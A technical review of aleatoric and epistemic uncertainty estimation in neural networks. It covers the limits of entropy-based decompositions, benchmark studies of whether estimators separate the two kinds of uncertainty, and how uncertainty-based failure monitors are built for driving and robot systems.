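Distance from the training data also differs from disagreement between models. A stop sign twice the usual size may be far from every training image even though all plausible models would recognise it. For this reason, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, do not test their epistemic estimates on unusual inputs. Such a test assumes that inputs far from the training data have high epistemic uncertainty, but in the Bayesian definition epistemic uncertainty depends on which models remain plausible. Distance does not measure aleatoric uncertainty either, so engineers need another estimator for that.

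### One ceiling for both entropy terms

The entropy of a prediction is at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates add up to the total entropy, so their sum cannot exceed this maximum. If every network outputs 50 percent for each of two classes, the aleatoric estimate reaches 0.693 and the epistemic estimate must be zero, even if the networks have never learned the object.

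The effect starts well below the maximum. Suppose fog settles around the street sweeper, and the four networks' predictions move from 95 and 5 percent to 65 and 35 percent, still averaging 50 percent. The aleatoric estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.65, and the epistemic estimate falls from 0.49 to 0.05. The networks have learned nothing more about street sweepers, but an alarm based on the epistemic estimate would probably switch off. Uncertainty about predicted angles has no such ceiling, because a variance can grow without limit.

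Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the same conflict at the start of training. Before a model has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at the maximum. The aleatoric part, computed as the difference between them, would then have to be zero, however random the outcomes really are. They conclude that this difference can at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

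In practice, the entropy formulas err in the opposite direction, because the epistemic estimate doesn't peak when the learner knows nothing. Wimmer and colleagues represent complete ignorance by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Total uncertainty is then 0.693, of which the formulas assign 0.5 to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.193 to epistemic. The epistemic estimate reaches its maximum only if half the models are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, as in the earlier example with two plausible models. Wimmer and colleagues therefore think mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. A supervisor who reserves handovers for high epistemic readings could be misled, since total ignorance about an object would show up mostly as aleatoric uncertainty.

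The aleatoric estimate also changes with what the models have learned, although true aleatoric uncertainty does not. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on 1 to 100 percent of two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They used ensembles and the Laplace approximation, which needs less computation because it estimates from a single trained network how far its parameters could vary. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training data grew, so part of it was reducible.

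In another of their experiments, networks trained on rectangles were tested on irregular polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost only the epistemic estimate rose, while with the ensemble the aleatoric estimate rose too. The polygons were equally unfamiliar to both systems, so a driver's display might recommend a handover with one method but not the other.

### Networks that report their own epistemic uncertainty

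To avoid the extra computation of an ensemble, some researchers have trained a single network to output its own epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over probabilities. For a coin, this distribution might cover probabilities of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 after a few tosses and concentrate near 0.7 after thousands.

A network can learn ordinary probabilities by minimising a suitable loss function, called a proper scoring rule. Squared error is one example. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the network minimises its average squared error by outputting 0.7. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that this method fails for the network's uncertainty about its own probability.

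Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10. One network puts all its weight on a 0.7 probability of heads. Another puts half on 0.5 and half on 0.9, which better reflects how little ten tosses can establish. A common type of loss function averages the squared error over the network's distribution. For a toss that lands heads, the first network's loss is 0.3² = 0.09 and the second's is (0.5² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 0.13. For tails, the losses are 0.49 and 0.53. The second network's loss is 0.04 higher in both cases, and this difference equals the variance of its distribution. A network that minimises this loss will therefore put all its weight on a single probability after ten tosses, just as it would after a million. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens with every convex loss, including squared error and the usual loss for classifiers.

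Researchers had tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for confident reports. Bengs and colleagues prove that a very small penalty still leaves the network certain from the start, while a large one keeps it uncertain no matter how much data it receives. The reported uncertainty therefore depends heavily on the penalty weight, which the engineer chooses. In their simulation with a fair coin, reported uncertainty could range from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (no certainty). After 10 tosses, it was 0 with a penalty weight of 0.00001, about 7.4 with a weight of 0.1 and almost 10 with a weight of 10. With the largest weight, it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses.

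The proofs do not settle whether some intermediate penalty would work. Bengs and colleagues mention that the penalty's weight could shrink as the data grow, but then the engineer's schedule controls the uncertainty rather than the learner. The underlying difficulty is that training data contain outcomes but no correct values for epistemic uncertainty. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends scoring rules to distributions over probabilities and finds that they encourage the right report if the target distribution is already known, which is not the case in ordinary training.

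These theorems don't apply to ensembles, since nobody trains an ensemble's members to report how much they disagree. But their training doesn't reward the right amount of disagreement either, because each member learns only to reduce its own error. The disagreement that remains after training comes from their different random starting points.

### Why the epistemic share shrinks in large networks

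Several studies have found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty fall as networks grow, even when the networks still lack training data. Researchers call this epistemic collapse. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (September 2026), Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues trace part of this collapse to the arithmetic of small ensembles.

If every model is completely certain, the aleatoric estimate is zero and each model in effect casts one vote. Five models choosing between two classes can then split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives a total uncertainty of 0, 0.500 or 0.673. A total between these values requires at least one model to be less than certain, and that model's entropy counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

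For example, if the averaged prediction is 98 percent for one class and 2 percent for the other, the total uncertainty is 0.098. The aleatoric estimate is then lowest if all the models but one assign 100 percent to the first class.

| Number of models | Lowest possible aleatoric estimate | Highest possible epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

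If five models give one of two classes an average probability of 98%, the epistemic estimate can't exceed about a third of the total uncertainty, regardless of what the networks have learned. For it to make up the whole total at that average, it would take 50 models, with 49 certain of one class and one certain of the other. The limit falls as the average approaches certainty. Larger networks tend to give more confident predictions, so the epistemic share can shrink simply because the networks have become more confident.

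Christensen and colleagues prove that with N models, the aleatoric estimate never exceeds log(2) ÷ N in configurations where one model splits its probability between two classes and each of the others assigns all of its probability to a single class. This limit is 0.139 for five models and 0.069 for ten. They also prove that, for two classes, these configurations form the boundary of the region of impossible values. For three or more classes this is a conjecture, which their simulations and trained networks support. The exact shape of the region is therefore still unproved for most image classifiers, which have more than two classes.

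Christensen and colleagues trained EfficientNet image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, leaving three classes out of the training. They then tested whether uncertainty estimates from ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout could pick out images from the missing classes. As the networks grew, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20 percent in the largest. Accuracy improved, and so did detection of the missing classes. But the aleatoric estimate often detected those images better than the epistemic one, even though an epistemic estimate is supposed to reveal unfamiliar classes. Earlier benchmarks had also found the two estimates strongly correlated.

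Adding networks to the ensemble improved detection and raised the epistemic share of total uncertainty. Part of that increase is a statistical artefact, because small ensembles underestimate, on average, how much networks disagree. After Christensen and colleagues applied a standard correction, the average epistemic estimate changed little as the ensemble grew, except when there were fewer networks than classes.

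They do not claim that the impossible region is the only cause of collapse. Another explanation, which they attribute to Kirsch (2025), is that a large network itself behaves like an ensemble. It averages many internal estimates before it produces an output, so the outputs of two large networks differ less than those of two small ones. The experiments cover one type of network and two datasets of small images, and they cannot show how much each cause contributes in a car.

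Collapse matters to a supervisor even though detection improved. AUROC can rise while all the scores shrink, but an alarm compares each score with a fixed threshold. If a manufacturer installs a larger network and keeps the old threshold for epistemic uncertainty, the alarm may sound less often for unfamiliar objects. Engineers would need to choose a new threshold after every such change.

### Proposed repairs

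In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) propose using variance instead of entropy and calculating it separately for each class. They treat each class as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the object is a pedestrian. If a model gives "yes" a probability p, the variance of the answer is p × (1 − p). The aleatoric estimate is the average of these variances across the models, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of p across the models. Adding up each estimate over the classes gives a figure for the whole prediction.

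Measuring uncertainty separately for each class is useful for drivers. Suppose one network gives 97 percent to "van", 2 percent to "truck" and 1 percent to "pedestrian", and another swaps the figures for van and truck. Overall epistemic uncertainty is high, but for "pedestrian" it is zero, so the car doesn't need to alert the driver. Sale and colleagues give the example of a cancer scan on which the model was sure about melanoma but uncertain about lung cancer and lymphoma. A doctor could label more scans for those two diseases only.

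Class-by-class variance also removes one of the defects that Wimmer and colleagues identified in entropy, because it gives the same weight to a gap between two models' predicted probabilities wherever it occurs, while entropy gives it more weight near 0 or 100 percent. Sale and colleagues derive both measures from a general method that also works with other loss functions. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss for someone who knows only the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest expected loss for someone who also learns which model is right, averaged over the models. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is how much learning the right model would reduce the expected loss. Log loss, the usual loss for classifiers, gives entropy, and squared error gives variance.

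A designer could also base the loss on the consequences of the car's actions. Alamri and colleagues describe a related proposal by Bickford-Smith and colleagues (2025), who define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss among the available actions. Suppose braking has a loss of 4 units and always prevents a collision, while hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 100. The table compares the epistemic estimates for two pairs of models, where the models in each pair differ by 20 percentage points.

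| Probability of a pedestrian from each model | Entropy | Variance for "pedestrian" | Action cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1% and 21% | 0.062 | 0.010 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the car should brake whichever model is right, so knowing which one is right would not reduce the expected loss. In the second, the average probability is 11 percent, and the car should brake, with a loss of 4. If the 1 percent model were right, the car could drive on with an expected loss of 1. If the 21 percent model were right, it should still brake. The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, so knowing which model is right would reduce the expected loss by 1.5 units. In this example, entropy reflects the value of that knowledge better than variance does, although variance has the theoretical appeal of treating equal gaps equally.

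Using variance instead of entropy does not solve the other problems. Two models that both give 99 percent to the wrong class still have an epistemic estimate of zero. If all models output 50 percent, all of the uncertainty is still counted as aleatoric. Under complete ignorance, with every probability equally plausible, only a third of the variance is epistemic. Small ensembles also still limit the epistemic share. If five models give an average of 98 percent to one class and 2 percent to the other, at most 8 percent of the variance can be epistemic, compared with at most about a third of the entropy.

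Variance also did not clearly improve the detection of images from outside the training collection. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on one collection of images and tested whether they could use epistemic uncertainty to pick out images from another. The AUROC was 0.88 with variance and 0.90 with the usual entropy method for networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It was 0.76 with both methods for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers.

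Class-by-class variance makes it possible to estimate uncertainty with little compute for large language models, which take too much compute to train several times. Grünefeld and colleagues calculate how strongly a single model's output would change if its parameters shifted slightly, assuming that all the parameters are equally uncertain. They square this sensitivity to get the epistemic estimate, and use p × (1 − p), with p taken from the model's own output, as the aleatoric estimate. But the variance formula gives the same expression for the total variance when the average prediction is p, so the aleatoric estimate includes any epistemic part. Their combined estimate predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a test in which plausible answers conflict, but did little better than guessing on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

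Complete ignorance calls for a different method, in which the learner keeps a set of plausible predictions without assigning weights to them. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) discusses such learners. One existing measure takes the lowest entropy in the set as aleatoric uncertainty and the gap between the lowest and highest as epistemic. If every probability from 0 to 1 is plausible, the lowest entropy is 0 and the highest is 0.693, so the measure classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, as it should when the learner knows nothing.

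Hofman and colleagues note that no split yet found for such sets gives all three quantities the desired mathematical properties. Without weights, a single unusual model can also dominate the result. If nine networks give 99 percent to "clear road" and a tenth gives 50 percent, the epistemic estimate is 0.64 with the set and 0.10 with the averaging method. The set-based estimate would alert the driver if the tenth network had detected something real, but it would trigger an equally strong alert whenever one network out of ten was badly trained.

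## Benchmark experiments: whether estimators separate the two kinds

The formulas show how an estimate of one kind of uncertainty can include some of the other, but not how much this happens on real images or text. Researchers measure this by training networks on standard datasets and examining both estimates. The true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties of a photograph are unknown, so every experiment needs a substitute for them.

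The simplest design compares the two estimates with each other. If both rank a thousand images in nearly the same order, from least to most uncertain, the second adds little to the first. Rank correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite.

Other researchers test each estimate on a task that should need only its own kind of uncertainty. They use the epistemic estimate to detect images unlike the training data, and the aleatoric estimate to predict which images get different labels from different people. If the two estimates are separate, each should do well on its own task and badly on the other's.

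A more direct test changes one kind of uncertainty and retrains the network. For example, if engineers delete most of the cyclists from a car's training photographs, the epistemic estimate for cyclists should rise and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same.

### Nineteen methods on two image collections

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) made the first broad comparison. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh rebuilt nineteen methods and tested them all on CIFAR-10. They tested eighteen on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because one method had memory problems there. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, give many predictions for each image, so the entropy formulas can split their total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

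On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A supervisor shown both estimates would tend to see them rise together. An alternative to the entropy formulas gave similar results. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the test on corrupted photographs, which should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, but the correlations on ImageNet fell only slightly.

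The next test, of epistemic uncertainty, used photographs, half of them clean and half corrupted. The corruptions were strong enough to lower the network's accuracy by 27 percent. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance from the training data detected the corrupted images best. However, it was the only method trained on examples of the same corruptions, and its lead disappeared when the corruptions became one step more severe. Another method based on distance from the training data came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. Training on the same corruptions therefore seems to have mattered more than measuring distance.

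Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet labels from several annotators per image and took the entropy of each image's labels as its true aleatoric uncertainty. Almost every method's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with this entropy. The Mahalanobis score was nearly unrelated to it, as an epistemic estimate should be. When they paired that score with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. They consider such pairs, which come from different parts of the network, more promising than splitting one total uncertainty into two components.

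The estimates from the entropy formulas often did better at the task meant for the other estimate. The aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic estimate was surprisingly good at predicting where annotators disagreed.

A supervisor cares more about whether the machine is wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues also used each score to predict the network's errors. Most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of the uncertainty score from an ordinary classifier. Two methods that train a single network to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty did clearly better, but their networks also classified fewer images correctly, and the advantage disappeared in comparisons at similar accuracy.

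The Mahalanobis score came closest to pure epistemic uncertainty, but it was the worst guide to errors on ordinary photographs, where it did not separate errors from correct answers. A car that called the driver only when this score was high might do so for a badly distorted image, but probably not when the network misclassified an ordinary cyclist.

### Changing one kind at a time

De Jong and colleagues object that most tests check only whether each estimate responds to its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency. Total uncertainty passes such a test for both kinds because it rises with either, even though it doesn't separate them. They prove that separate estimates need both consistency and orthogonality, which means that each estimate is unaffected by the other kind of uncertainty.

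The benchmark experiments test the two properties by retraining networks. One experiment cut the training set to 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75 percent of its size and compared the results with those from the full set. Less training data means more epistemic uncertainty, while the randomness of the labels stays the same on average. The other experiment shuffled between 0 and 100 percent of the training labels in steps of 10. The photographs and their number don't change, but the labels depend less on the photographs, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. Both experiments used the rise in the network's error rate to measure how much uncertainty had been added.

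De Jong and colleagues ran these tests on CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, a small dataset of wine measurements, and brain recordings from people imagining movements. They compared the entropy split with Gaussian logits, which applies Kendall and Gal's variance method to the raw scores a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. The table shows results for ensembles of ten networks, averaged over the four datasets. Each number is the correlation between an estimate and the error rate, and the leakage columns show its absolute value.

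| Split | Epistemic estimate, less data (ideal: 1) | Aleatoric estimate, less data (ideal: 0) | Aleatoric estimate, shuffled labels (ideal: 1) | Epistemic estimate, shuffled labels (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Gaussian logits | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With the entropy split, each estimate responded to its own kind of uncertainty but also to the other kind. Gaussian logits separated the two less well. Their epistemic estimate followed label shuffling almost perfectly and training set size only weakly, so in practice it measured aleatoric uncertainty.

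In most cases the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues gave small training sets more passes through the data, so that every network trained for the same number of steps. When they kept the number of passes fixed in a toy problem, networks with few examples drew overly simple boundaries between the classes, and the aleatoric estimate was high for small sets instead. An engineer could therefore reverse the direction of the leakage by changing how long the network trains.

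To rank the methods, de Jong and colleagues average the four distances from the ideal values into one score, where 0 is perfect. A system that showed total uncertainty under both labels would get 0.5 at best, since it would pass both consistency tests but fail both orthogonality tests. Random numbers would also get about 0.5, because they would pass only the orthogonality tests. Averaged over the four datasets, Gaussian logits did no better than a system that doesn't separate the two kinds, scoring between 0.51 and 0.73 depending on how the researchers generated the multiple predictions. The entropy split scored between 0.36 and 0.46. It did best with Flipout, a method that adds random noise to the weights in the last layers of a single network, and second best with ensembles, which scored 0.43.

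The starting weights also made a large difference. Engineers often take a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and adapt it to their own task, a shortcut that a manufacturer might well use. De Jong and colleagues built an ensemble this way, adapting three networks to CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights. The epistemic estimates became very small, and both leakage correlations rose above 0.9. The score was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for training from scratch. This result is plausible because networks that start from the same weights are likely to make more similar predictions.

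The best result in the study comes from an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate when the training set shrank and only 0.015 when the labels became noisier. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the error rate even when only the size of the training set changed. De Jong and colleagues conclude that only the ensemble's epistemic estimate is separate from the other kind of uncertainty. An alert that warns a driver about unfamiliar objects would use the epistemic estimate.

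That success rests on little data, because training on ImageNet takes so much computation. Each correlation comes from four points (four sizes of training set or four levels of label noise) and a single run. The textbook 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.015 from four points is about −0.96 to 0.96. That interval is too wide here, because each point averages over many test images and repeated runs on CIFAR-10 varied little. But a correlation near zero can also miss a nonlinear relationship. If the epistemic estimate were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 at four evenly spaced levels of noise, the correlation would be exactly zero.

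Correlation can also exaggerate a failure. If an aleatoric estimate rose steadily from 0.500 to 0.503 as the training set grew, the correlation would be perfect, but an alarm with a sensible threshold would behave the same. De Jong and colleagues' score shows whether an estimate moves with the wrong kind of uncertainty, but engineers would still have to check how far it moves.

De Jong and colleagues also left one class out of the training set and tested whether the estimates could detect it, which closely matches the street sweeper example. The epistemic estimate should pick out the missing class, while the aleatoric estimate should do no better than guessing. For ensembles with the entropy split, the average AUROC was 0.741 for the epistemic estimate and 0.743 for the aleatoric. Every method they tried behaved this way, so they left the test out of their score. They suspect that the networks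 give unfamiliar objects nearly the same internal features as familiar ones.

### The dispute over correlation

De Jong and colleagues don't accept the strong correlations on ImageNet as proof that the estimators fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If the two kinds coincide in the data, even perfect estimates of them must be correlated. For example, a company may have few photographs taken at night, and those photographs are also dark. Night scenes are then high in both kinds of uncertainty and day scenes are low in both, so correct estimates of either kind would put the scenes in a similar order. Estimates that completely mix the two kinds would also be correlated, so the correlation can't show whether the estimators separate them.

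Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that ambiguous photographs are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network also has less experience with them. To measure how much correlation this makes unavoidable, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with the annotators' actual disagreement and correlated that with each model's epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the two estimates is at least 0.78, so the researchers attribute most of the difference to the formulas.

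The figure of 0.45 is weaker evidence than it looks, because annotator disagreement is a rough measure. Many photographs tie for the same value, which limits how high any rank correlation can go. The best aleatoric estimate reached only 0.46 against the same labels, so an epistemic estimate at 0.45 predicts disagreement about as well. That could mean that the epistemic estimate also picks up a lot of aleatoric uncertainty, or that the two kinds of uncertainty really do coincide.

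Measurement error makes an observed correlation smaller than the real one. For example, if each measure shared half its variance with what it is supposed to measure, and the errors were unrelated, an observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to a real one of 0.9. Nobody has shown that the errors are this large, but the unavoidable correlation could be well above 0.45, and the gap that Mucsányi and colleagues attribute to the formulas would then be smaller. The pair of scores with a correlation of 0.15 is also inconclusive, because the Mahalanobis score was trained on corrupted images and may measure only how corrupted an image looks.

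The retraining experiments avoid the problem because shuffling labels adds only one kind of uncertainty, regardless of how the two kinds coincide in the original photographs. These experiments still showed leakage in both directions on the four smaller datasets, and the two groups agree on that point. The groups disagree mainly about the epistemic estimate on ImageNet, where their networks also differed. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks, and de Jong and colleagues started from random weights.

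The two ImageNet findings could also both be true, because one group compares individual photographs and the other compares averages over a whole test set. Suppose an estimator gives two photographs epistemic estimates of 0.10 and 0.30, then 0.05 and 0.35 after the labels are shuffled. The average is 0.20 both times, so the estimator passes the test based on averages even though both estimates changed. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on a whole dataset doesn't guarantee success on a single image, and a supervisor always has to decide about a single case.

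### Segmentation, concepts and faces

Later experiments moved from naming the object in a photograph to harder tasks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that label every pixel of a medical image, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue. It combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five ways of treating epistemic uncertainty, one of which was to leave it out, for a total of nineteen usable combinations. It tested these on lung scans, scans of tumours in the upper throat and photographs of the retina, each with outlines from four or five specialists.

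The epistemic estimate had to detect unfamiliar images, and the aleatoric estimate had to predict where the specialists' outlines differed. Total uncertainty had to match the network's error rate. For the lung and throat scans, the unfamiliar images were artificially distorted copies. For the retina, they came from two other brands of camera, which is closer to what a hospital would encounter after buying new equipment.

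Christensen and colleagues then compared the estimate that should suit each task with one that should not. They convert the ratio of the two results into a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if the estimate that should suit the task performs better. If the epistemic estimate detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.80 and the aleatoric one with 0.60, the score would be 0.18. They warn that the score doesn't directly measure whether the estimates depend on each other, because the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network also affect it.

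In most cases, the estimate intended for a task did better at it than the other estimate, unlike in the ImageNet benchmark. Ensembles usually did best, both at the tasks and in the comparison between estimates. A plain ensemble of ordinary networks had the best average performance rank on the throat and retina images and was close to the best on the lung scans. All the networks started from random weights, which fits the observation that pretrained networks separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly, but the data and tasks also differed from those in the ImageNet benchmark.

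Except in the ensembles, the two estimates were still not fully separate, since the aleatoric half of a combination affected how well it detected unfamiliar images. The epistemic estimates also averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric ones, so total uncertainty was nearly the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding the two did not help.

The study also shows how a sensible estimate for each pixel can give a bad warning for the whole image. Uncertainty is usually highest along the edge of an object, and large objects have longer edges. If a program averages over the pixels, it may flag every large lung nodule as unfamiliar and pass every small one. Christensen and colleagues divided the uncertainty by the length of the edge, which worked best on the lung scans. A car that adds up uncertainty over a camera image could make a similar mistake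 with a nearby lorry.

Another approach obtains the two numbers from separate parts of a network instead of splitting one total. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. Their system first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and uses these to predict the overall rating. Five small networks estimate probabilities for each concept, and the lowest and highest form an interval, or credal set. The variance between the five is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained to predict disagreement or uncertainty among annotators, gives the aleatoric estimate.

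On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of up to 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked a concept as "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. However, the estimate was trained on that kind of label, and when Mukherjee and colleagues removed the specially trained output, the correlation also dropped to 0.356. On comments labelled with 28 emotions, the correlation was only 0.198. The method therefore works best where many people have labelled the same examples, and few driving datasets are likely to have such labels for rare scenes.

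The epistemic estimate, by contrast, correlated with errors. The rank correlation ranged from 0.07 for the emotions to 0.36 for film reviews, and was about 0.3 for restaurant reviews. For the restaurant reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues also split the predictions at the median of each estimate and reported the accuracy in each group.

| | Low aleatoric estimate | High aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
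| Low epistemic estimate | 78.8% correct | 85.7% correct |
| High epistemic estimate | 56.6% correct | 65.3% correct |

Predictions with high epistemic uncertainty had roughly double the error rate or more, whereas those with high aleatoric uncertainty were slightly more accurate than the rest. The meaning of "unknown" probably explains this. Annotators marked the noise level as unknown in about three quarters of cases, presumably because most reviewers never mention it. The one-word review "Disappointing." leaves the food, service and noise level unknown, but its overall verdict is obvious. An aleatoric estimate for the concepts therefore doesn't measure how unclear the final answer is.

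Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two estimates cannot merge because they come from different parameters. Their tests partly support this. Adding more networks strengthened the link between the epistemic estimate and errors but hardly affected the aleatoric estimate, and changing how they trained the aleatoric output left the epistemic one almost unchanged. But both outputs use the same encoding of the text, so both estimates can still rise on the same sentence.

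Another test corrected the concepts with the highest uncertainty of each kind. On film reviews, correcting those with high aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, and correcting those with high epistemic uncertainty raised it by 2.1. The values treated as correct for the film reviews came from a language model rather than from people. On the restaurant dataset, the gains were 18.7 and 6.4 points, but these figures are hard to interpret because the test is described as replacing the top five concepts and the dataset has only four.

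*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) uses the entropy split to decide how to handle photographs of faces. Ten people voted on the emotion in each photograph. If the epistemic estimate is above a threshold, the system rejects the photograph as unfamiliar and sends it to a person. If only the aleatoric estimate is high, it reports that the expression is ambiguous. Otherwise it gives its answer.

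In an ensemble of five networks, disagreement among the voters had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.586 with the epistemic estimate, even though the epistemic estimate is supposed to reflect unfamiliar faces rather than ambiguous ones. De Jong and colleagues had already rejected these votes as a test of separation, because people may disagree about a face when its expression is truly ambiguous or when its signs are hard to spot, and a network could learn the signs from more examples. The 0.586 therefore doesn't prove that the epistemic estimate picks up aleatoric uncertainty, and the 0.657 is only partial evidence that the aleatoric estimate measures it.

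The epistemic estimate detected distorted photographs only moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.699 at the highest level of distortion. But Inoshita and Ueno report that when both methods rejected the same share of unfamiliar images, two thresholds kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous but familiar faces as a single uncertainty score. Estimates that overlap heavily can therefore still improve a decision if they differ enough on the cases that matter.

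These two systems send opposite cases to people. Inoshita and Ueno ask for human review when epistemic uncertainty is high, as de Jong and colleagues would. Mukherjee and colleagues respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more training data, and ask for human review when aleatoric uncertainty is high, because people may legitimately differ about such a text. That makes sense if the purpose of the review is to decide a question such as what should count as an insult. If the purpose is to catch errors, their table supports reviewing the other group, since the system was right 85.7 percent of the time in the group it sends to reviewers and only 56.6 percent of the time in the group it doesn't.

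### What a benchmark can show about a deployed system

An estimator's failure on a benchmark is more informative than a pass. The failures show that engineers can't assume an estimate measures the kind of uncertainty it is named for, even if it comes from a standard formula and a well-trained network. A pass applies only to the combination of network, training method and data that was tested. Mucsányi and colleagues found that, for nine of their thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted the ranking on ImageNet.

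The reliability of the uncertainty scores also varied between the two collections. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet photographs increasingly heavily, accuracy fell below 25 percent, but the scores remained almost as good at ranking errors above correct answers. On CIFAR-10, the scores deteriorated along with the accuracy. A manufacturer who tested on only one collection could misjudge whether warnings still work in bad conditions.

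The benchmarks also rely on imperfect substitutes for true uncertainty. Distorting a photograph may add both kinds of uncertainty, because it hides details and makes the image look strange. Annotators see the same photograph as the network, so their disagreement is weak evidence of the advantage that a driver with a different view has over the network.

De Jong and colleagues advise against using separated estimates in high-stakes settings without a thorough evaluation in the same setting. Their full protocol requires training each method 54 times, which means 540 networks for an ensemble of ten, though they show that fewer steps give similar results. A car company could run a smaller test on the cases it cares about. It could train the network without any street sweepers and compare the epistemic alarm on sweepers with the alarm on familiar pedestrians who are mostly hidden. The pedestrians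 would have to stand behind real vans, because a black rectangle pasted over the image would be unfamiliar to the network.

If the alarm sounded for 80 percent of the sweepers and 10 percent of the hidden pedestrians, the company would know roughly how well the alarm separates these two cases at the threshold used in the car. A test on still images would not show whether the alarm comes early enough for the driver to act.

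## Driving and robot experiments: which kind predicts failure

A driving network chooses a new steering angle many times a second, and one bad angle does little harm if the next one corrects it. Experiments on cars and robots therefore count failures of the whole task, such as leaving the road or dropping a cup, instead of wrong labels on still images. They can also measure how far ahead of a failure the warning comes.

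### How engineers build a failure monitor

A failure monitor is a program that runs alongside an automated system and continuously computes a score, usually an uncertainty estimate. It warns when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold from recordings of normal runs, so that the score rarely exceeds it when nothing is wrong. They test the monitor on runs with failures, counting the failures it caught and the false alarms, and measuring the seconds between each warning and the failure.

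The threshold determines how many false alarms the supervisor can expect in normal use. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, divided simulated drives into short windows and kept the highest uncertainty score in each. They fitted a probability distribution to the scores from sunny drives and tried thresholds expected to exceed the scores of 95 to 99.999 percent of normal windows. With one-second windows, the 95 percent threshold allows a false alarm every 20 seconds of normal driving, and the 99.9 percent threshold allows one about every 17 minutes.

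Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, set one threshold for a robot arm's entire run. They recorded 50 successful runs, took the highest score from each, and used the second highest of these 50 values as the threshold. This method, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees that the chance of a false alarm in another successful run is at most 5 percent if conditions stay the same. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, which may be when the supervisor most needs the warnings.

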